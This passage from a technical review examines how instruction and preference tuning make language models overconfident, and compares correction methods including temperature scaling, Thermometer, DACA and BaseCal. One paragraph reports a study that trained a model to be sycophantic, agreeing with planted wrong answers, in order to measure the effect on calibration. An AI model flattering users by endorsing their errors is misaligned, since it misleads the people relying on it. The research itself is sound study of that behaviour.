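He and colleagues ran a more direct test in 2023. They started from the fact that a response combines a choice of answer with a choice of format, such as opening with an option letter or with an explanation. If each response y has exactly one format F, its probability splits into two factors:

p(y|x) = p(y|x, F) · p(F|x)

The first factor describes answer uncertainty, the model's uncertainty between the possible answers once the format is settled. The second describes format uncertainty. Suppose a base model opens with an option letter 20% of the time and chooses A in 70% of those cases. The probability that its response opens with A is 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.14. Training it to answer with a letter should raise the 0.2 to nearly 1 and leave the 0.7 unchanged, so the model gives A a probability of about 0.70. If training also raises the 0.7 to 0.95, the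 model becomes overconfident.

To measure the factors separately, the researchers wrote the options as "(A)", "(B)" and so on. The probability of the opening bracket roughly measures the choice of format, and the probability of the letter after it roughly measures the choice of answer.

They first looked at 7-billion-parameter models at successive stages of tuning. Every stage raised confidence on MMLU, whether or not accuracy improved. One series of models went through SFT and then RLHF on human preferences, so it adds a little to the limited direct evidence about RLHF.

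In their main experiment, He et al. fine-tuned Llama-1 13B, a base model, to judge whether two questions were duplicates. They trained three versions, which differed only in the tokens that counted towards the training loss: the opening bracket, the option letter, or both. They varied the brackets and labels to keep the model from memorizing one layout, and used LoRA to limit overfitting.

On MMLU, the version trained only on the bracket used the right format without worked examples. Its accuracy, confidence and ECE were close to those of the base model with five examples. The versions trained on the letter or on both tokens were overconfident.

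Training on the right answers to one task had therefore made the model overconfident on another. A likely reason is that the fine-tuned model could often judge with high confidence whether two questions were duplicates, and this confidence carried over to harder exam questions. This would also fit the good results of SFT in *Know When You're Wrong*, where the training and test questions were of the same kind.

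The experiment used SFT on one narrow task, so it is only indirect evidence about preference tuning. But He and colleagues give a similar argument for preference data. If the right response beats the wrong one in every comparison, widening the gap between their scores always lowers the reward model's loss. Optimizing the language model against such a reward then pushes the probability of the preferred answer towards 1.

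The split between format and answer is only approximate, because training on the bracket also changed the probability of the letters, and vice versa. In free text, there may be no point where the format ends and the answer begins, so the researchers present their training method as a proof of concept.

The researchers also tested whether examples in the prompt could restore calibration in two families of already-tuned Llama models, Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat, on seven tasks. Five worked examples could change the format of the responses but had little effect on calibration. With the prompt laid out as a conversation, examples did improve calibration, but only to the level of the plain prompt, at which the models were still overconfident. The answer probabilities themselves had changed in these tuned models, so correcting the format was not enough.

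### Newer evidence from 2026

Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) compared three matched pairs of base and tuned models in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* and found that tuning consistently raised confidence in answers and worsened calibration, with little change in accuracy. The models' explanations also became more alike. Sharpening would produce this pattern, but the study does not identify the cause.

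Another possible cause is the chat template, the layout that marks which parts of a conversation come from the user and which from the assistant. Researchers usually use it only when testing tuned models. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated its effect from that of tuning by running six tuned models on MMLU with and without the template and comparing them with their base models. Like OpenAI, they computed ECE over all four options.

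Tuning without the template raised ECE by 0.13 on average, and adding the template raised it by another 0.03. Most of the increase therefore comes from the tuned weights rather than the template. The total effect varied widely between models. ECE went from 0.06 to 0.11 in Llama 3.1 70B, but from 0.06 to 0.42 in Gemma 3 4B.

The researchers then asked tuned models how confident they were in a given answer. The answer appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn. Models were more confident in answers presented as their own. The average difference was 0.16 when the researchers measured confidence by the probability of the token "true", 0.18 when the models stated a percentage, and 0.27 when they chose from a scale from "very low" to "very high". OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 0.08 to 0.22.

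The effect extended to answers that the models would not have chosen. Each model judged all four options in turn, so its confidences should have added up to about 100%. The average total was between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they came from the user.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that models treat having given an answer as a sign that they must have been confident in it. The prompts also differed slightly in wording, with "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other, which may account for part of the gap. Because this comparison covered only tuned models, it does not show that preference tuning created the bias.

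The result is contrary to what we would expect from sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. A sycophantic model should be more confident in the user's answers. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested whether training a model to be sycophantic damages its calibration, using GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on prompts containing a planted wrong answer. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with that answer, lost 1 for contradicting it, and earned 0.2 for hedging. It could also earn up to 0.5 for using words that express certainty.

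Despite the paper's title, calibration hardly changed. On 1,000 MMLU questions, ECE was 0.097 before training and 0.103 afterwards, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.38). A control model trained with SFT on correct trivia answers had an ECE of 0.099.

Sahoo also reports that some miscalibration remained after a correction that can adjust each option separately. The sycophantic model's ECE was then 0.042, compared with 0.037 for the control. But the original model's ECE after the same correction was higher, at 0.060, so the remaining error is weak evidence that sycophancy does lasting damage to calibration.

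The training may have been too weak to have much effect. Before it, the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, which Sahoo attributes to earlier instruction tuning. So the original model was probably not a true base model, and the earlier tuning may already have damaged its calibration. The formula for π* also gives little reason to expect a large change, because a reward for agreeing with a planted answer would not necessarily favour any particular option on an ordinary exam question.

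### Choosing an answer or reporting a belief

Even a reward that depends only on correctness produces overconfidence. In the earlier example, the answer to a set of questions is A 70% of the time and B otherwise. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, A's average reward is 0.7 and B's is 0.3. If the reference model gives A its correct probability of 0.7 and β is 0.1, the ideal tuned model gives A a probability of 0.99.

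Whether this overconfidence is a fault depends on how the probability is used. Suppose A is the right answer to 70% of a set of questions and B is the right answer to the other 30%. A model that randomly answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time will be right on 58% of them, while a model that always answers A will be right on 70%. The second model is better for people who want a single answer, even though its answer probability is badly calibrated.

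On this view, a base model's probabilities predict which text will come next, and with a suitable prompt they can serve as estimates of how likely each answer is to be right. After tuning, they describe only how likely the model is to give each answer. If a tuned model assigns answer A a probability of 0.99, it will almost always answer A, but there is no reason for that probability to match the chance that A is right.

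This kind of overconfidence would be fairly easy to correct. With the same reward and the same β, reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 become 0.92, 0.992 and 0.99996. Their order stays the same, and a temperature of 5.7 brings them back to 0.60, 0.70 and 0.86. This correction is inexact, but close enough to suggest why a single temperature worked well in Kadavath and colleagues' quick experiment.

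The argument makes poor calibration of answer probabilities unsurprising, but it does not show that a tuned model still has a calibrated estimate elsewhere. A model can choose the best answer without representing how much better it is than the others. The KL penalty preserves some information about that difference, and a weaker penalty preserves less.

The view also does not explain why models are poorly calibrated when they give their confidence as a percentage, since the output they choose is then a report of their own uncertainty. In the study by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, all six tuned models gave less well calibrated percentages than their base models. This may be partly because reward models give higher scores to responses that express high confidence.

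## Does rescaling with a single temperature restore calibration?

Temperature scaling is the easiest way to correct an overconfident model, because it fits only one number and doesn't change the weights. It usually removes most of the overconfidence on questions like those used to fit the temperature. On other questions, the same temperature may correct too little or too much, and it sometimes makes calibration worse.

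### Fitting the temperature

The method is older than modern neural networks. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace it to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether a set of probabilities was calibrated. Guo and colleagues made it a standard remedy for overconfident neural networks in 2017. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers that the model has not been trained on, and record the logits it gives to the options.
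2. Choose a value of T, divide every logit by it and apply softmax.
3. Compute the average log loss (also called the negative log likelihood) on the right answers.
4. Find the T with the lowest log loss, and divide the logits by it on all new questions.

The rescaled probability of option k is

p_k(T) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T) = p_k^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

The right-hand form uses only the original probabilities, so the method also works for someone who can't see the logits.

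Suppose a model gives its chosen option a probability of 0.97 on every question and the other three options 0.01 each, but is right only 68% of the time. Setting T = 2.5 raises each probability to the power 0.4, which turns 0.97 into 0.988 and 0.01 into 0.158. Dividing by the total for all four options, 1.463, gives 0.68 for the chosen option and 0.11 for each of the others. The log loss falls from 1.49 at T = 1 to 0.98 at T = 2.5. At T = 5 it rises to 1.08, because the confidence is then only 0.45.

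Mattei and Loureiro prove that the log loss has a single minimum as long as the model gets at least one of the calibration questions wrong, so a simple search will find the best T. If the model gets them all right, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero and the probability of the model's top answer approaches 1. With a very small set of questions this could happen by luck, and fitting T would then make an overconfident model more overconfident. Requiring T to be at least 1 prevents this.

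### Results on familiar kinds of question

In the quick experiment by Kadavath and colleagues in 2022, a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the calibration of their RLHF models. The same value worked on all three tests, as we would expect if RLHF had mainly sharpened the models' probabilities. They also mention earlier work on gender bias, in which RLHF models scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature.

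Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a single temperature could not fix. Their evidence is a set of reliability diagrams for one training recipe from 2022, so we can infer little from it about how far the result extends to current models, which are trained much more heavily.

Similar temperatures turn up in newer models. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) fitted a temperature of 3.3 to Google's Gemma 3 12B, using 40,000 two-option questions about latitude. The fit minimized ECE instead of log loss, so 3.3 is only roughly comparable to the earlier temperature.

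Tan and colleagues ran a broader test, fitting a separate temperature for each of four sets of questions that models answer in their own words: TriviaQA, Natural Questions, WebQuestions and SQuAD. Average ECE across the four fell from 0.38 to 0.06 for the tuned Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.49 to 0.10 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0.37 to 0.06 for Olmo2-7B.

The results on MMLU were less even. ECE fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for Llama, but only from 0.25 to 0.17 for Olmo2 and from 0.26 to 0.23 for Qwen2.5. One possible reason is that the large training set distributed with MMLU comes from other tests, so a temperature fitted on it may not suit MMLU's own questions.

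### What a temperature cannot change

Dividing the logits by a temperature preserves their order, so it never changes the model's top answer, even when that answer is wrong. Mattei and Loureiro show that temperature scaling is the only linear method with this guarantee. More flexible methods, which multiply the logits by a matrix and add constants, can change the top answer and may lower accuracy.

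The effect on discrimination depends on the number of options. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) writes the confidence in the chosen option as

confidence = 1 / (1 + Σ_j exp(−Δ_j / T))

where Δ_j is the gap between the top logit and the logit of option j, and the sum runs over the options not chosen. With two options there is only one gap. A question with a larger gap has a higher confidence at every temperature, so the order of the questions stays the same and AUROC cannot change.

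*From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) reports an example of this, using yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Raising the temperature lowered the ECE and Brier score of a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, but AUROC barely changed. The model still got every question wrong where it had given the wrong answer a higher logit.

With three or more options, rescaling can change how questions rank by the model's confidence. Suppose a model gives the four options of one question probabilities of 0.90, 0.033, 0.033 and 0.033, and those of another 0.88, 0.12, and almost nothing for the last two. At T = 2.5, the 0.90 falls to about 0.55, while the 0.88 falls only to about 0.69, so the model is now more confident about the second question. A high temperature raises small probabilities the most proportionally, and the first question has three small probabilities to raise, while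 the second has one larger one and two that are close to zero.

Such a reversal could help or harm discrimination, depending on which question the model is more likely to get right. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* argues that these reversals make little practical difference because few pairs of questions switch order.

Temperature scaling also can't lower the confidence in the chosen option below 0.25 with four options or 0.50 with two, however high T is. If a model is right on only 40% of its confident answers to yes-or-no questions, no temperature can calibrate those answers.

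*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) has an example close to this limit. The researchers took a model that had been trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers and gave its confidence as a number. They treated each number as the probability of "correct" against "incorrect". On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the best temperature was about 47.9. Rescaling narrowed the range of confidences from 0.5–1 to 0.50–0.62, and a confidence of 0.90 became 0.51.

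A temperature that high suggests the stated numbers had very little to do with whether the answers were right. Rescaling made the numbers less misleading but didn't help anyone tell which answers to trust. The paper concludes that for this purpose a better ranking of the answers matters more than better calibration.

### Why a temperature fitted on one dataset fails on another

Tan and colleagues also fitted a temperature on one of their four free-form datasets and applied it to the others. For Llama 3.1 8B, ECE was on average 0.089 higher than with a temperature fitted on the dataset being tested. The largest increase across their three models was 0.216.

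A borrowed temperature still gave much better calibration than no temperature scaling. Adding 0.089 to the average ECE of 0.06 with a matched temperature gives roughly 0.15, compared with 0.38 for the uncorrected model. The uncorrected model was so overconfident on these datasets that almost any reduction in confidence would have helped.

Tan and colleagues blame differences in accuracy between datasets, and the earlier example shows why. The model that gives its choice a probability of 0.97 needs T = 2.5 if it is right 68% of the time. Suppose it gives the same probabilities on two other datasets, an easy one where it is right 90% of the time and a hard one where it is right 45% of the time.

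| Dataset | Accuracy | T needed | Gap with no correction | Gap with T = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used for fitting | 0.68 | 2.5 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Easy | 0.90 | 1.4 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hard | 0.45 | 5.1 | 0.52 | 0.23 |

The borrowed temperature halves the gap on the hard dataset but leaves the model overconfident. On the easy dataset, it triples the gap and makes the model underconfident.

Mattei and Loureiro explain this more generally. At the best temperature, the model's actual log loss on the calibration questions equals the log loss it would have if its own probabilities were true. Fitting the temperature therefore matches the model's average uncertainty to its performance on one set of questions. The match holds on a new set only if the model's probabilities change by the right amount when its accuracy changes.

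If tuning had only sharpened a calibrated model, one temperature would work on every dataset. Tuned models need different temperatures for different datasets, which suggests that tuning did something more complicated, or that the models were not equally well calibrated on all the datasets before tuning.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested a larger difference between the data used to fit T and the test data. They chose four tuned models, partly for their poor calibration, and measured ECE on a mixture of four multiple-choice tests. They fitted T either on questions from the same mixture or on Alpaca, the dataset of general instructions and responses that Zhu and colleagues used for SFT.

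| Model | ECE uncorrected | T fitted on the same mixture | T fitted on Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 |
| Olmo2-7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 |

A single temperature fitted on matched questions brought all four models to an ECE below 0.06. The temperature fitted on Alpaca left Tülu 3 and Vicuna worse calibrated than they were with no correction, and it helped Mistral only a little. For Olmo2 it worked almost as well as the matched temperature, so fitting on a distant dataset can sometimes work.

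Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, suggest why fitting the temperature to general text works poorly. Only a small share of the tokens in a normal reply carry an answer or a fact. A temperature fitted to every token mostly reflects the rest, and can leave the model overconfident on the tokens that carry answers and facts.

Two papers from 2024 tested Llama-2-Chat 7B on MMLU with temperatures fitted on different data. Xie and colleagues fitted theirs on general instructions with responses written by GPT-4. Shen, Das and colleagues, in *Thermometer*, treated each of MMLU's 57 subjects as a separate task and fitted a temperature either on the other 56 subjects or on the tested subject itself.

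| Source of T | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions (Xie and colleagues) | 0.298 | 0.270 |
| Other MMLU subjects (Shen and colleagues) | 0.260 | 0.119 |
| The same MMLU subject (Shen and colleagues) | 0.260 | 0.062 |

Rescaling worked better when the questions used to fit the temperature were closer to the test questions. The 0.062 is a best case, because Shen and colleagues fitted that temperature using the answers to the tested task. The values before rescaling differ partly because Xie and colleagues pooled all the questions, while Shen and colleagues averaged over subjects.

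People ask chatbots about too many topics for a developer to collect labelled questions on each one in advance. Two methods from 2024 try to solve this problem by predicting the temperature.

### Predicting a temperature for each task

Thermometer, a method from Shen and colleagues, needs questions from the new task but not their answers. A small network takes the language model's internal representation of each question as input and outputs a temperature. The task's temperature is the average of these outputs across its questions.

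The researchers train the network on other tasks for which they do have answers. They adjust it until its predicted temperatures give a low log loss on those tasks, with a mild penalty for extreme temperatures. The language model itself doesn't change, and answering takes only about 0.5% longer.

Shen and colleagues trained Thermometer, which predicts a temperature for each subject, on 56 MMLU subjects at a time and tested it on the one left out. For Llama-2-Chat 7B, it reduced average ECE from 0.260 to 0.078 and improved calibration in all 57 subjects. One temperature shared by all subjects gave 0.119, so predicting separate temperatures closed most of the gap between that and the best case of 0.062. The temperatures predicted for the 7B model also improved the calibration of the 13B and 70B versions.

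Thermometer's advantage over a shared temperature was smaller in other tests. On 23 more varied tasks from BIG-bench, the difference for the same model was within the noise. For free-form answers, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was correct and calibrated the probability of "Yes". Thermometer reduced ECE from 0.127 to 0.065 in this test, but a shared temperature reached 0.071, and a separate temperature fitted to each dataset's own answers reached 0.029.

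Thermometer beat ordinary temperature scaling only when the new task had fewer than about 30 labelled questions. A hospital or law firm that can check a few dozen answers by hand may therefore do as well by fitting T directly. Thermometer is most useful when nobody knows in advance what people will ask, but then there may be no clear "task" to average over.

Shen and colleagues tried giving each question its own predicted temperature instead, which worked slightly less well than averaging. It seems the network could estimate how overconfident the model was on a type of question, but its estimates for single questions were noisy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) has since adapted Thermometer for models that go through rounds of self-improvement.

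### Predicting a temperature for each token

Adaptive temperature scaling, the method of Xie and colleagues, predicts a separate temperature for each token. It adds one transformer layer, which computes the temperature from the model's final hidden states and can therefore use information that the logits alone do not contain. All the candidates for the next token share that temperature, so the most likely one stays the same. But two questions can have different temperatures, so their order by confidence can change even when each has only two options.

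The researchers trained the layer on the same GPT-4 instructions as their single temperature and tested it on three other datasets. On MMLU, the layer reduced the ECE of Llama-2-Chat 7B from 0.298 to 0.125, while the single temperature reduced it only to 0.270. For Qwen-7B-Chat, the layer reduced ECE from 0.141 to 0.050, and the single temperature reduced it to 0.093.

Gains on TriviaQA were less consistent. ECE fell from 0.221 to 0.069 for Llama-2-Chat 7B but only from 0.272 to 0.254 for Qwen. On the 13B Llama model, the adaptive method and the single temperature had nearly the same ECE (0.061 and 0.065), and the single temperature had the better Brier score.

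The largest reductions were on TruthfulQA, where Llama-2-Chat 7B went from 0.507 to 0.197. But its Brier score after the correction was 0.264. The model was right 32% of the time, so giving every answer a confidence of 0.32 would have scored a better 0.218. The other two models also scored worse on this test than a constant confidence would have. The adaptive method removed much of the overconfidence on TruthfulQA, but the resulting confidences would not help anyone pick out the right answers.

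Much of the adaptive method's improvement also came from a change in the loss. Xie and colleagues used the normal log loss when the model's top token was right. When it was wrong, they trained the layer to spread probability evenly over the whole vocabulary, which pushes confidence down harder. With the normal loss throughout, the adaptive method had an ECE of 0.226 on MMLU for Llama-2-Chat 7B, not far below the 0.270 of a single temperature. The new loss lowered it to 0.125. They fitted the single temperature only with the normal loss, so the comparison may overstate the benefit of adaptive temperatures.

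A later comparison was fairer to the single temperature and reached the opposite conclusion. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) let both methods use either loss. They tested three tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SQuAD, and fitted each method on about 60,000 questions from the same dataset as the test. To calculate confidence, they sampled ten responses per question and grouped them by meaning.

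Overall, the single temperature gave better calibration and better discrimination than the adaptive method. Lamb and colleagues argue that a layer that can adjust each token separately lowers its loss by fitting common filler words, which don't affect whether the answer is right. A single temperature can't do this because it applies to the whole response.

The two papers don't directly contradict each other. Xie and colleagues took their calibration data from unrelated instructions, where a single temperature does badly, while Lamb and colleagues used matched questions, where it does well. Lamb and colleagues also measured confidence in the meaning of an answer, whereas Xie and colleagues used token probabilities.

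A fitted temperature can improve discrimination when the model generates new responses at that temperature. When Lamb and colleagues used the spread of meanings among Qwen2.5-7B's responses to predict its errors on TriviaQA, a fitted temperature raised AUROC from 0.77 to 0.85. The temperature affects which responses the model produces, and so which meanings appear and how often. The earlier guarantees about the chosen answer and the order of questions don't apply here, because they assume that someone is rescaling a fixed set of option probabilities.

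## Can the base model serve as a reference for its tuned version?

Fitting a temperature normally requires questions with known answers, preferably similar to the questions the model will be used on. If the base model's confidence matches how often it is right, researchers can instead adjust the tuned model's confidence to match the base model's, which requires little more than the questions themselves.

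On multiple-choice tests, using the base model as a reference works about as well as fitting a temperature with labels. On short free-form answers, it removes about half of the calibration error. But in a 2026 test on models that reason at length before answering, the base model's confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Matching the base model's probabilities

He and colleagues proposed the simplest version in 2023. They still divide the tuned model's logits by a single T, but they choose the T that minimizes

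Σ_i KL(p_base(·|x_i) ‖ p_T(·|x_i))

Here p_base is the base model's distribution over the options of question x_i, and p_T is the tuned model's distribution after rescaling. The formula does not include the right answer. If tuning has only sharpened the distribution, as in the earlier example with four options, some value of T makes the two distributions match exactly.

Fitting the temperature to the base model's probabilities helps most when there are very few questions to fit on, and He and colleagues used only five per task. A model that is right on 70% of a task's questions will get all five right about 17% of the time. The log loss on the labels is then lowest at a temperature near zero, which makes an overconfident model even more so. The base model's probabilities are a less noisy target, because each question supplies a number such as 0.7 instead of just "right" or "wrong".

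The researchers arranged the five questions in all 120 possible orders and compared the two models on whichever question came last. The other four served as worked examples, because base models are better calibrated with examples in the prompt. Those examples include their answers, so this version still needs a few labels.

On Llama-2-Chat 70B, the method was the only one that beat the uncorrected model on all seven tasks from the earlier comparisons. Ordinary temperature scaling on the same five questions made calibration worse on some of the tasks.

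The paper also lists the ECE for each of MMLU's 57 subjects, treated as separate tasks. The table shows the average of those figures and the number of subjects whose ECE got worse.

| Method | Average ECE | Subjects made worse |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.174 | – |
| T fitted to five answers | 0.150 | 23 |
| T fitted to the base model | 0.096 | 8 |

The base model is clearly a better guide than five labels, but it can make calibration worse. In high school biology, for instance, ECE rose from 0.086 to 0.190. Using T = 2.5 for every subject, the value Kadavath and colleagues found for their own RLHF models, worked almost as well, with an average ECE of 0.112. Most of the gain therefore came from lowering the model's confidence at all, and a smaller part from adjusting the amount for each subject.

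### Leaving out the questions on which the models disagree

The base model's confidence applies to its own answer, so when the tuned model chooses a different option, that confidence is weak evidence of whether the tuned model is right. Luo and colleagues designed disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA) to address this problem.

They first consider an ideal case, in which the base model is perfectly calibrated and the tuned model copies its confidence exactly. The tuned model's confidence still differs from its accuracy, by the share of questions on which the two models disagree times the difference in their accuracy on those questions. If the models disagree on 20% of questions, and the tuned model is right on 60% of those and the base model on 25%, the tuned model is underconfident by 0.2 × 0.35, or 0.07.

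Disagreements also distort the fitted temperature. The tuned model from the previous section gives its chosen option 0.97 and each of the other three 0.01. Suppose the base model gives that chosen option 0.75 on the 80% of questions where the two models agree, and only 0.20 on the 20% where they disagree. Fitting the temperature T on the agreements alone gives T = 2.1 and a confidence of 0.75. Fitting it on all the questions gives T = 2.7, which lowers the confidence to 0.64 on every question, including those where the models agree.

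DACA simply drops the disagreements from the sum:

Σ_i 1{both models choose the same option on x_i} × KL(p_base(·|x_i) ‖ p_T(·|x_i))

The factor in front is 1 when the models agree and 0 when they don't, so DACA fits the temperature only on questions where they agree. It then applies that temperature to all questions, which assumes that it also suits the ones where the models differ. If the tuned model in the example is right on 75% of the agreed questions and 60% of the others, its accuracy is 0.72, and DACA's 0.75 is closer than the 0.64 from fitting on all questions. If it is right on only 30% of the others, its accuracy is 0.66, and fitting on all questions would have been better. DACA works best when the tuned model's accuracy on the questions where the models differ is much higher than the base model's confidence on them.

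Luo and colleagues also offer a proof that disagreements can raise T without limit. They argue that, with k options, the best T for a question is infinite whenever the base model gives the tuned model's choice a probability below 1/k. This is correct for two options but not in general. The derivative of the divergence shows that the best T is infinite only if the average of the tuned model's logits, weighted by the base model's probabilities, is no higher than their unweighted average.

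Suppose the tuned model's logits are 10, 9, 0 and 0 and the base model's probabilities are 0.20, 0.78, 0.01 and 0.01. The average of the logits weighted by those probabilities is 9.02, which is above their plain average of 4.75, so the best T is finite, at about 3.4. This holds even though the base model gives the tuned model's first choice a probability below 1/4. The tuned model's second choice is the base model's first, and a completely flat distribution would no longer favor it. In practice, however, when the researchers fitted T for the chat model Yi-1.5-9B only on disagreements from two MMLU subjects, T kept climbing as training went on.

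### How well DACA works

The table compares DACA with an ordinary temperature fitted on the same validation questions and their answers. All the models are tuned versions.

| Model and test | ECE uncorrected | DACA | T fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, MMLU | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Yi-1.5-34B, MMLU | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama-3-70B, MMLU | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |
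| Qwen2.5-72B, MedMCQA | 0.218 | 0.039 | 0.041 |
| Llama-3-70B, MedMCQA | 0.198 | 0.035 | 0.036 |

DACA's small lead on MMLU is probably due in part to how the test was set up. The researchers fitted a separate temperature for each subject on a small validation set, and a small number of labels gives a noisy estimate. On MedMCQA, where they set aside 30% of the questions for fitting, the two methods were practically tied. This suggests that a base model's confidence works about as well as the correct answers for fitting a single temperature.

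DACA does not need the tuned model's own base model, so it can calibrate closed models such as GPT-4o. On MedMCQA, Luo and colleagues calibrated GPT-4o against three small open base models. Its ECE fell from 0.212 to 0.080 with Llama-3-8B, 0.078 with Qwen2.5-7B and 0.070 with Gemma-3-12B. The better calibrated the base model, the lower GPT-4o's resulting ECE; the base models' own ECEs were 0.095, 0.070 and 0.044, respectively. Results for DeepSeek-V3 were similar.

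Using Gemma's base model to calibrate GPT-4o is useful in practice, but the base model supplies only an outside estimate of how hard the questions are. Its confidence is probably somewhat low for GPT-4o, because an answer is more likely to be right when a much stronger model also chooses it. Gemma's base model contains no information about GPT-4o's probabilities before OpenAI tuned it, so DACA's success is not evidence that a tuned model still holds its old uncertainty.

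The method works less well on free-form answers. Luo and colleagues asked models whether their own answers to TruthfulQA were correct, and treated "Yes" and "No" as two options. ECE fell for all six tuned models, from 0.31 to 0.05 for Qwen2.5-32B but only from 0.47 to 0.25 for Qwen2.5-14B. After the correction, the six Brier scores ranged from 0.252 to 0.331, all worse than the 0.25 that a model would score by reporting a confidence of 0.5 for every answer.

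Two later papers also use the base model as a reference but change how they compare the tuned model with it. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) argues that comparing only the final probabilities misses changes that tuning makes earlier in the computation. It computes a distribution over tokens at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B and its tuned version and tracks how far the two models' distributions diverge. *SupportCal* (2026) goes back to fitting a single temperature against the model's own base version, but uses pretrained models to weight each question, whereas DACA either counts a question fully or leaves it out.

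### Using the base model's confidence itself

A temperature can change only the scale of the tuned model's confidence. Tan and colleagues instead discard that confidence and use the base model's. In BaseCal-ReEval, the tuned model writes a reply y to a prompt x, and the base model then scores it:

c(x, y) = (1/n) Σ_t p_base(y_t | x, y_<t)

The reply has n tokens, and y_<t stands for the tokens before token t. The base model processes the prompt and the tuned model's reply without generating any text, and the confidence is the average probability it assigns to the reply's tokens. Two answers that both get 0.99 from the tuned model may get 0.9 and 0.4 from the base model, so this method can improve discrimination, unlike temperature scaling with two answer options.

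It also partly avoids the disagreement problem, because the base model now rates the tuned model's answer instead of its own. But if tuning has taught the tuned model something new, the base model will rate the correct answer too low.

This approach requires a second model to process every reply. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026), which uses a similar transfer of confidence as a baseline, points out that DACA needs the reference model only while fitting the temperature.

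BaseCal-Proj, Tan and colleagues' cheaper version, avoids running the base model at all once training is over. A language model's last layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state for each position in the text, and an output layer turns this into logits. The researchers run both models on the same questions and replies, collect the pairs of hidden states, and fit a matrix W and a vector b to minimize

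(1/n) Σ_t ‖W h_tuned,t + b − h_base,t‖²

This is ordinary linear regression from the tuned model's states to the base model's. At test time, the method applies W and b to the tuned model's hidden state, passes the result through the base model's output layer, and averages the token probabilities as before. The tuned model writes its answers from its original states, so their quality doesn't change. Training used at most 10,000 questions per dataset and didn't use their correct answers.

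The table shows ECE on five datasets, averaged over the tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo2-7B.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | BaseCal-ReEval | BaseCal-Proj | T fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.242 | 0.057 | 0.070 | 0.047 |
| MMLU | 0.204 | 0.041 | 0.058 | 0.142 |
| WebQuestions | 0.399 | 0.181 | 0.195 | 0.078 |
| Natural Questions | 0.483 | 0.264 | 0.286 | 0.084 |
| SQuAD | 0.524 | 0.277 | 0.320 | 0.082 |
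| Average | 0.370 | 0.164 | 0.186 | 0.087 |

On TriviaQA, both methods come close to a temperature fitted with labels, and on MMLU they do much better. The labelled temperature failed on MMLU for Qwen2.5 and Olmo2, perhaps partly because it was fitted on questions from other tests. That can't be the only reason, because DACA drew its questions from the same training set and reached 0.070 and 0.056 for these two models, against 0.226 and 0.171 with labels. The tuned models may have seen some of these questions with their answers during tuning. If so, they would answer unusually many of them correctly, and a temperature fitted with labels would correct too little.

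The results on Natural Questions and SQuAD are poor. An ECE near 0.27 is about half the original error, but confidence and accuracy still differ by roughly 27 percentage points on average. With BaseCal-Proj, Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.41 on SQuAD.

Averaging over tokens is one likely cause, because easy tokens raise the average even when another token is uncertain. If the base model gives "New" a probability of 0.30 and then "York" 0.99, the average is 0.65, although the whole name has a probability of only 0.30. Names and dates often have this pattern, so the average overstates confidence most on questions that models usually get wrong. SQuAD is hard in this setting because its questions were written to accompany a passage, which the prompt left out.

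It is also possible that the base models are overconfident on these datasets. Tan and colleagues show reliability diagrams for base models only on TriviaQA, where the method works well. In either case, using a reference can't make the tuned model better calibrated than the reference is.

### Changes in training, size and subject

On TriviaQA, BaseCal-Proj reduced Olmo2's ECE after every stage of tuning, to 0.058 after SFT, 0.027 after DPO and 0.031 after RLVR. The uncorrected error rose from 0.163 to 0.212 as tuning went on, but the corrected error was lower after RLVR than after SFT.

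Larger models gave better results. The table shows ECE on TriviaQA for four tuned Qwen2.5 models, each paired with its own base version.

| Size | Uncorrected | BaseCal-ReEval | BaseCal-Proj |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.341 | 0.112 | 0.139 |
| 14 billion | 0.269 | 0.066 | 0.078 |
| 32 billion | 0.266 | 0.054 | 0.085 |
| 72 billion | 0.209 | 0.044 | 0.050 |

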